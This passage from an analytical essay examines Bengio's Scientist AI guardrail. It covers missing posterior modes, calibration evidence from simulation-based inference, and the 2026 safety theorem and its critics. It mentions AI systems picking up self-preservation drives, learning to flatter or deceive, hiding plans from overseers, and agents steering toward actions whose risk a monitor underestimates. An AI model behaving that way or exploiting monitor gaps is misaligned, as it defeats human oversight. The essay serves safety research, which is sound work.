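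Bengio considers missing modes the serious danger and is less worried about spurious ones. A spurious theory that wrongly predicts catastrophe makes the guardrail too cautious, but the approximation still includes the correct theory. However, probabilities must sum to 1, so a spurious theory also lowers the probability of the others. In the last column, it pushes the payroll theory below the cutoff, and the bound again falls to 0.02. This happens once the spurious theory takes more than about three quarters of the total probability.

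Such a large spurious mode should be comparatively easy to catch, because it would make up four in five of the theories the network generates, and developers could check those against the data. But checking the samples does not reveal a missing theory, because it hardly ever appears among them.

Local inaccuracy is the easiest error to allow for. If the network never understates a posterior by more than a factor of ten, the guardrail can divide α by ten. Every theory with an exact posterior of at least α then stays in the plausible set, which is all the 2024 proof requires. The plausible set becomes larger, however, so the guardrail blocks more actions. If the network misses a mode, it might understate the posteriors of theories there by a factor of a billion, or it might set them to zero, in which case no finite factor would be enough.

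### How to look for missing theories

Bengio's main remedy is to train the network on theories from a second, more exploratory generator as well as on its own. If the second generator produces a good theory to which the network assigns too little probability, the mismatch between that probability and the theory's prior times likelihood gives a training error that developers can use to correct the network. Reinforcement learning uses similar methods to find actions that an agent has neglected, but exploring theories puts nobody at risk. The method can correct only the omissions that the second generator finds.

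Another remedy is to start with every theory that people have written down. Bengio would have the AI read the scientific literature and reject whatever conflicts with the data. Published theories would also get higher prior probability, because a short reference can replace a long description. About 27 bits are enough to pick out one of a hundred million papers. The AI might then miss a theory only if humans had missed it too.

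That would help with general knowledge, such as which chemicals explode. But many dangers depend on local facts. No scientific paper discusses whether a particular company's payroll system needs a particular folder, so the guardrail would have to construct that theory itself from what it has learned about payroll systems and servers.

Bengio also argues that if the same network proposes actions and checks them, any theory missing when it checks will also be missing when it proposes. The system therefore cannot deliberately use a dangerous mechanism that its theories leave out. It could still trigger the mechanism by accident, and the argument does not apply when the guardrail checks an agent that someone else trained.

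A guardrail could also spend more time on difficult decisions, sampling more theories and revising its estimate before a risky action. Bengio compares this to AlphaGo, which improved on its network's initial evaluation of a Go position by exploring possible continuations. Further sampling makes the guardrail more likely to find a theory that the sampler can reach, but if a Monte Carlo run cannot cross from one good theory to another, the extra samples may only increase the guardrail's confidence in the first.

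The remaining protection is a safety margin. If the estimated probability of harm is never off by more than 0.02, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 can reject everything with an estimate above 0.03. Bengio and colleagues (2026) recommend such margins and propose that the system withhold an answer when its uncertainty is large. They leave to future work how to measure the uncertainty that comes from limited computing power, and without that measurement nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

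### How well calibrated are approximate posteriors?

The exploding bandit's posterior was exact, so it provides no evidence about the effects of approximation. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *simulation-based inference*, in which scientists use a simulator to estimate quantities they cannot observe, such as the masses of two colliding black holes. They can test a method by running the simulator with known values and checking how often the method's estimated regions contain those values. Its 95% regions should contain them 95% of the time.

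Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran this test on seven problems from fields including physics, epidemiology and ecology. They trained each method on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident in at least one setting, meaning its regions were too small and left out the true values too often. The problem tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee eliminating it.

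Some of the methods ran in rounds, with new simulations concentrated where the current estimate was high. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an early mistake can then reinforce itself, because later simulations avoid the region the method wrongly ruled out. This is the same as the missing-mode problem, but in a much smaller space.

Amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than the others. Testing an amortized method also took only about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with 2,800 for the others. This is because one trained network can handle thousands of simulated cases, whereas the other methods had to start again for each case.

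Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks also reduced overconfidence, but did not always remove it. A guardrail should instead calculate a cautious bound from each network and use the highest, because averaging can push a theory below the cutoff. If only one network in five finds the payroll theory, that theory's average posterior is 0.0034, which is below the cutoff of 0.004.

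Researchers have since found ways to make the errors more often cautious. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) describes "balancing", a training constraint that favors calibrated or underconfident estimates. In his experiments, balanced methods were often close to calibrated or too cautious. He also reduced overconfidence with Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set. They work even with few training simulations.

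These results are encouraging for science, but a guardrail needs a property that is harder to test. Hermans and colleagues measured average coverage over many cases, for credible regions of between 5% and 95%. A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior would pass this test. Even 5,000 tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.06%, while an agent that takes a million actions may need a threshold thousands of times lower. The test problems had at most three unknown quantities, and Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse behavior with more.

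They also assumed that the simulator was right. When real data differ from the simulations, a Monte Carlo run that converges still returns the posterior for the assumed theories, however badly those theories describe reality. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents a software library for amortized inference, explains that a neural estimate can drift away from even that posterior and may no longer match any coherent Bayesian update. A theorem about exact posteriors then does not apply to the network's output, even if the true theory is on the list.

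There are several partial remedies. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) trains a network to model both the posterior and the gap between simulation and reality. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the summary of the new data that the network takes as input.

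*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses a consistency check that works on real data. For an exact posterior, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, is the same number for every theory. If a network's estimates give different numbers, at least one estimate is wrong, and developers can train the network to reduce the discrepancy without knowing which theory is true. But like Bengio's training error, the check can expose a missing theory only if someone thinks to include that theory in the check.

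A guardrail's accuracy matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the network has had the least training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training. They expect that with more training, it will be overconfident on a smaller share of the queries that come up in use. But an agent that looks for actions the guardrail will allow may favor those whose risk the network underestimates.

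## What does the 2026 Scientist AI argument guarantee?

In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability that training produces a Predictor that repeatedly lets serious harm past its own guardrail. They do not measure how far a network's posterior is from the exact one, and their theorem does not bound the probability that a particular action causes harm.

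### Training without a stake in the outcome

The 2026 Scientist AI argument concerns the danger of an AI with goals that nobody chose. A language model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and further training for users' approval can teach it to flatter or deceive.

The Scientist AI's developers would start by relabeling the data. Most records become "communication acts", which state only that a particular person made a claim at a particular time. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs enter as facts. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record of the claim is true even though the claim is false. To explain the record, the Explainer, a companion network, has to generate "the Earth is flat" as one possible factor, and the Predictor has to give that statement a probability. The evidence as a whole fits better with a group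 of people sharing a false belief. Users can then ask whether a statement is true, rather than what a person would say about it.

The target of training is P_n, the exact posterior given a fixed dataset of n records. The developers must not reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition the paper calls *consequence invariance*. Bengio explained why in an April 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. An AI rewarded for accurate predictions of the future could do better by making the world easier to predict, for example by getting rid of the people in it. The Scientist AI would get credit only for explaining data that already exist. If its answers later change the world, the developers can include the results in the dataset for a later training run, but not in the current one.

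Bengio and colleagues also state the condition as a symmetry. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence which way it goes. If the prior treats up and down as mirror images, a consequence-invariant Predictor that pulls the number toward +10 has to pull it equally toward −10, so it cannot steer reliably to +10. It could still steer to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces, and they acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test from the outside.

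### How the guardrail decides

Before the system releases an answer, ordinary code around the Predictor asks it for two probabilities of harm, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it. The guardrail compares their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

rise = log-odds of Q(H | release) − log-odds of Q(H | withhold)

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate of P_n. The system withholds the answer if the rise reaches the release threshold. For rare harms, a rise of 0.7 roughly doubles the probability, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 2%.

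This rule limits the risk an answer adds, not the total risk. With a release threshold of 1, the guardrail would release an answer that increased the probability of harm from 20% to 35%. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is wrong if someone urgently needs to know how to stop a wound from bleeding. According to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis.

Both probabilities are estimates of the posterior average. The 2026 guardrail does not use a set of plausible theories or take the highest probability of harm among them, so the 2024 theorem about the cautious bound does not support it. In the folder example, suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the agent leaves the folder alone. Deleting the folder raises the posterior average to about 1%, an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. Under the payroll theory alone, deletion raises the probability to 30%, an increase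 of 6.1. With a release threshold of 3, the 2026 guardrail allows the deletion, while a guardrail that used the worst plausible theory would block it.

Bengio expects averaging over theories to make the system somewhat cautious by itself. He told 80,000 Hours that uncertainty about what counts as harm will probably lead the system to reject a request. This works if the worrying interpretation has a substantial posterior probability, but the payroll theory has only 1.7%.

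### The case for accuracy

The paper's standard for accuracy includes *epistemic caution*. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a query if it is confident and P_n is not:

Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n < 1 − ρ

When ρ is 0.1, it fails if it assigns harm a probability below 5% when P_n assigns harm a probability above 10%. Training satisfies the standard if, for every ρ, the share of queries in actual use that produce such failures approaches zero.

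The proof is that every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P_n, so if large gaps become vanishingly rare, failures do too. Bengio and colleagues assume but do not prove that large gaps become rare. They require a training objective whose only minimum is P_n, but this does not ensure that a real training run reaches P_n, and they give no rate at which it should approach.

The argument also allows for a remaining error. If Q is within δ of P_n with a probability of more than 1 − β, then with at least that probability, an estimate between l + δ and h − δ means P_n lies between l and h. This guarantee has two weaknesses for a guardrail. First, β depends on how often each query comes up, so the failures could all be among the rare queries about catastrophes. Second, δ is a difference in probability, while the guardrail compares log-odds. If Q is 0.01% and P_n is 1%, they differ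 by less than one percentage point, but Q's odds are too low by a factor of about 100. More training may eventually make δ small enough, but for a one-in-a-million harm, δ would have to be well below one in a million.

### The safety theorem

The safety theorem covers the imperfect, intermediate Predictors that training produces. In the theorem, a Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail for a whole deployment, rather than withholding every answer, increases the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, a limit that people choose. Both probabilities of H come from P_n.

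Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from P_n overall. Before training, when the networks are random, some share of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such share in any band. Training may then favor dangerous Predictors over others with the same loss. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

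P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove it, let w_B be the probability that the Predictor is in band B at a given step. The dangerous share of that band was at most R_shell before training, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands:

Σ w_B × (dangerous share of B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ w_B = C_bad × R_shell

The last step holds because the w_B add up to 1. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once we accept that C_bad exists. The main dispute is over how large R_shell and C_bad are.

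### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate R_shell with a guardrail meant to prevent a mental-health chatbot from gradually making many healthy users severely ill. Suppose this harm requires 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

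But this number is so small because it assumes that errors are independent. The same network judges all 10,000 replies, and a single misconception, such as the belief that flattering a lonely person is always harmless, could make it wrong about most of them. If one Predictor in a thousand had a misconception that was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 10⁻³, no matter how many approvals the harm required.

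An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each query, and assumes that the vectors in a band are equally likely to point in any direction. If the harm depends on 1% of the coordinates, then those coordinates contain on average 1% of a vector's squared length. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 2%, then with a million coordinates the paper's formula puts the proportion of dangerous Predictors in the band below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. But if errors tend to occur together, so that the vector has in effect only 1,000 independent directions, the bound rises to 14%. The paper acknowledges that the rarity of dangerous Predictors can "collapse" if harmful errors lie in directions where errors are common.

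In the interview, Bengio gave a simpler intuition, saying that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network could achieve only by incredible luck, and that such a network can do little evil. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he similarly argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. But a random network is harmless largely because it is incompetent. The theorem compares a trained Predictor with random networks that have the same loss. Late in training, these are the extremely rare ones that happen to predict just as well, and it is much less obvious that few of them are dangerous. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it needs this stronger claim and supports it with the geometric argument.

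The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal about which Predictors cause harm, so it could favor dangerous ones only by accident. This is a good reason to doubt that training would select for harmful behavior, but such accidents could still be common. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, and a shortcut that fails in the same way across thousands of conversations might be far more common in trained networks than in random ones of equal loss. If training increased the share of dangerous Predictors from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to one in a thousand, C_bad would have to be at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁷, and the theorem would still be true but would offer no reassurance.

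Bengio told 80,000 Hours that adding noise during training helps secure the guarantee. The paper, which came out later, says only that noise may make dangerous Predictors less concentrated and that its effect on C_bad still needs study.

Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. To investigate R_shell, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starts and looking for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Confirming a share of 10⁻¹² by random sampling alone would take trillions of samples. To investigate C_bad, they suggest testing whether gradients or other information available during training can predict which Predictors of similar loss are dangerous.

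### Harms outside the argument

The paper defines a dangerous Predictor using P_n because nobody knows the true distribution, P*. But P_n can be wrong about the world. If payroll does need the folder, a Predictor that matches P_n perfectly will still allow the deletion, and with A_safe at 3, this single decision would not make it count as dangerous. The paper still assumes realizability, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

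The argument for a small R_shell also applies only to harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones. Deleting the folder takes one wrong approval. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make that mistake, and the mistake were serious enough to exceed A_safe, R_shell would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computing power. A missing mode that leads to one harmful approval is a mistake of this kind.

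As in the exploding bandit, small risks can add up over a long deployment even with the exact posterior. Suppose the guardrail releases 1,000 answers, each raising the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If the increases add up, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The paper therefore needs a separate assumption that the ideal guardrail stays within A_safe over the whole deployment. It suggests giving the system a risk budget that covers all its answers, but leaves the details to later work. With this assumption and convergence to P_n, the system becomes safe in the limit even without a bound on C_bad, but a developer can't use this result to decide when to stop training.

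The argument also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Bengio said in the interview that a completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because there is always some way to bypass an imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and keeping the agent from exploiting questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. Yet the first use he suggests is checking agents that other companies have trained. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. The theorem does not justify that description if the monitored agent is looking for gaps in the guardrail.

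### Replies and criticism

Bengio and his co-authors respond to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Until then, they rely on safety margins and on the Explainer, which can reduce errors by averaging over several explanations. They add that a poor approximation does not in itself reward the Predictor for steering the world. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of hidden goals, but a Predictor without goals can still overlook the payroll theory.

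They also address the possibility that the Predictor knows things it does not reveal, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. They argue that if the network hid a harmful plan, the plan would have to appear in its stated explanations or make its answers deviate from P_n, and the training objective penalizes such deviations. They accept that the network may have beliefs it cannot express in language, so their argument only partly solves the problem.

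LawZero concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", and describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. In the limit, convergence to P_n does serve both accuracy and safety. Before then, wider safety margins make the system withhold more answers that would have been useful.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier design, objects that a system without goals can still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe how to build an AI agent that would do so. The guardrail could withhold that answer if it predicted the harm, but the 2026 paper does not cover people who deliberately misuse the system. The post also argues that nobody can learn the correct causal model without either acting on the world or making causal assumptions. The 2026 paper does make such assumptions, including that causes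 come before their effects and that the same mechanisms operate in the past and the future. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. That answers much of the objection, but the system would still depend on experiments that someone has already run or that its surrounding code arranges.

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that other critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and worry that it will come too late to matter. Bengio conceded part of this. The guarantee requires training from scratch, and LawZero had raised only about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026, though he expected much more from governments. LawZero plans to train models of under 10 billion weights from scratch. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which forfeits the guarantee, and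 check whether they become less deceptive without losing capability. Bengio said of the early versions that "probably the math doesn't apply", but he expects them to be good enough to reduce the risk while work on the full system continues.
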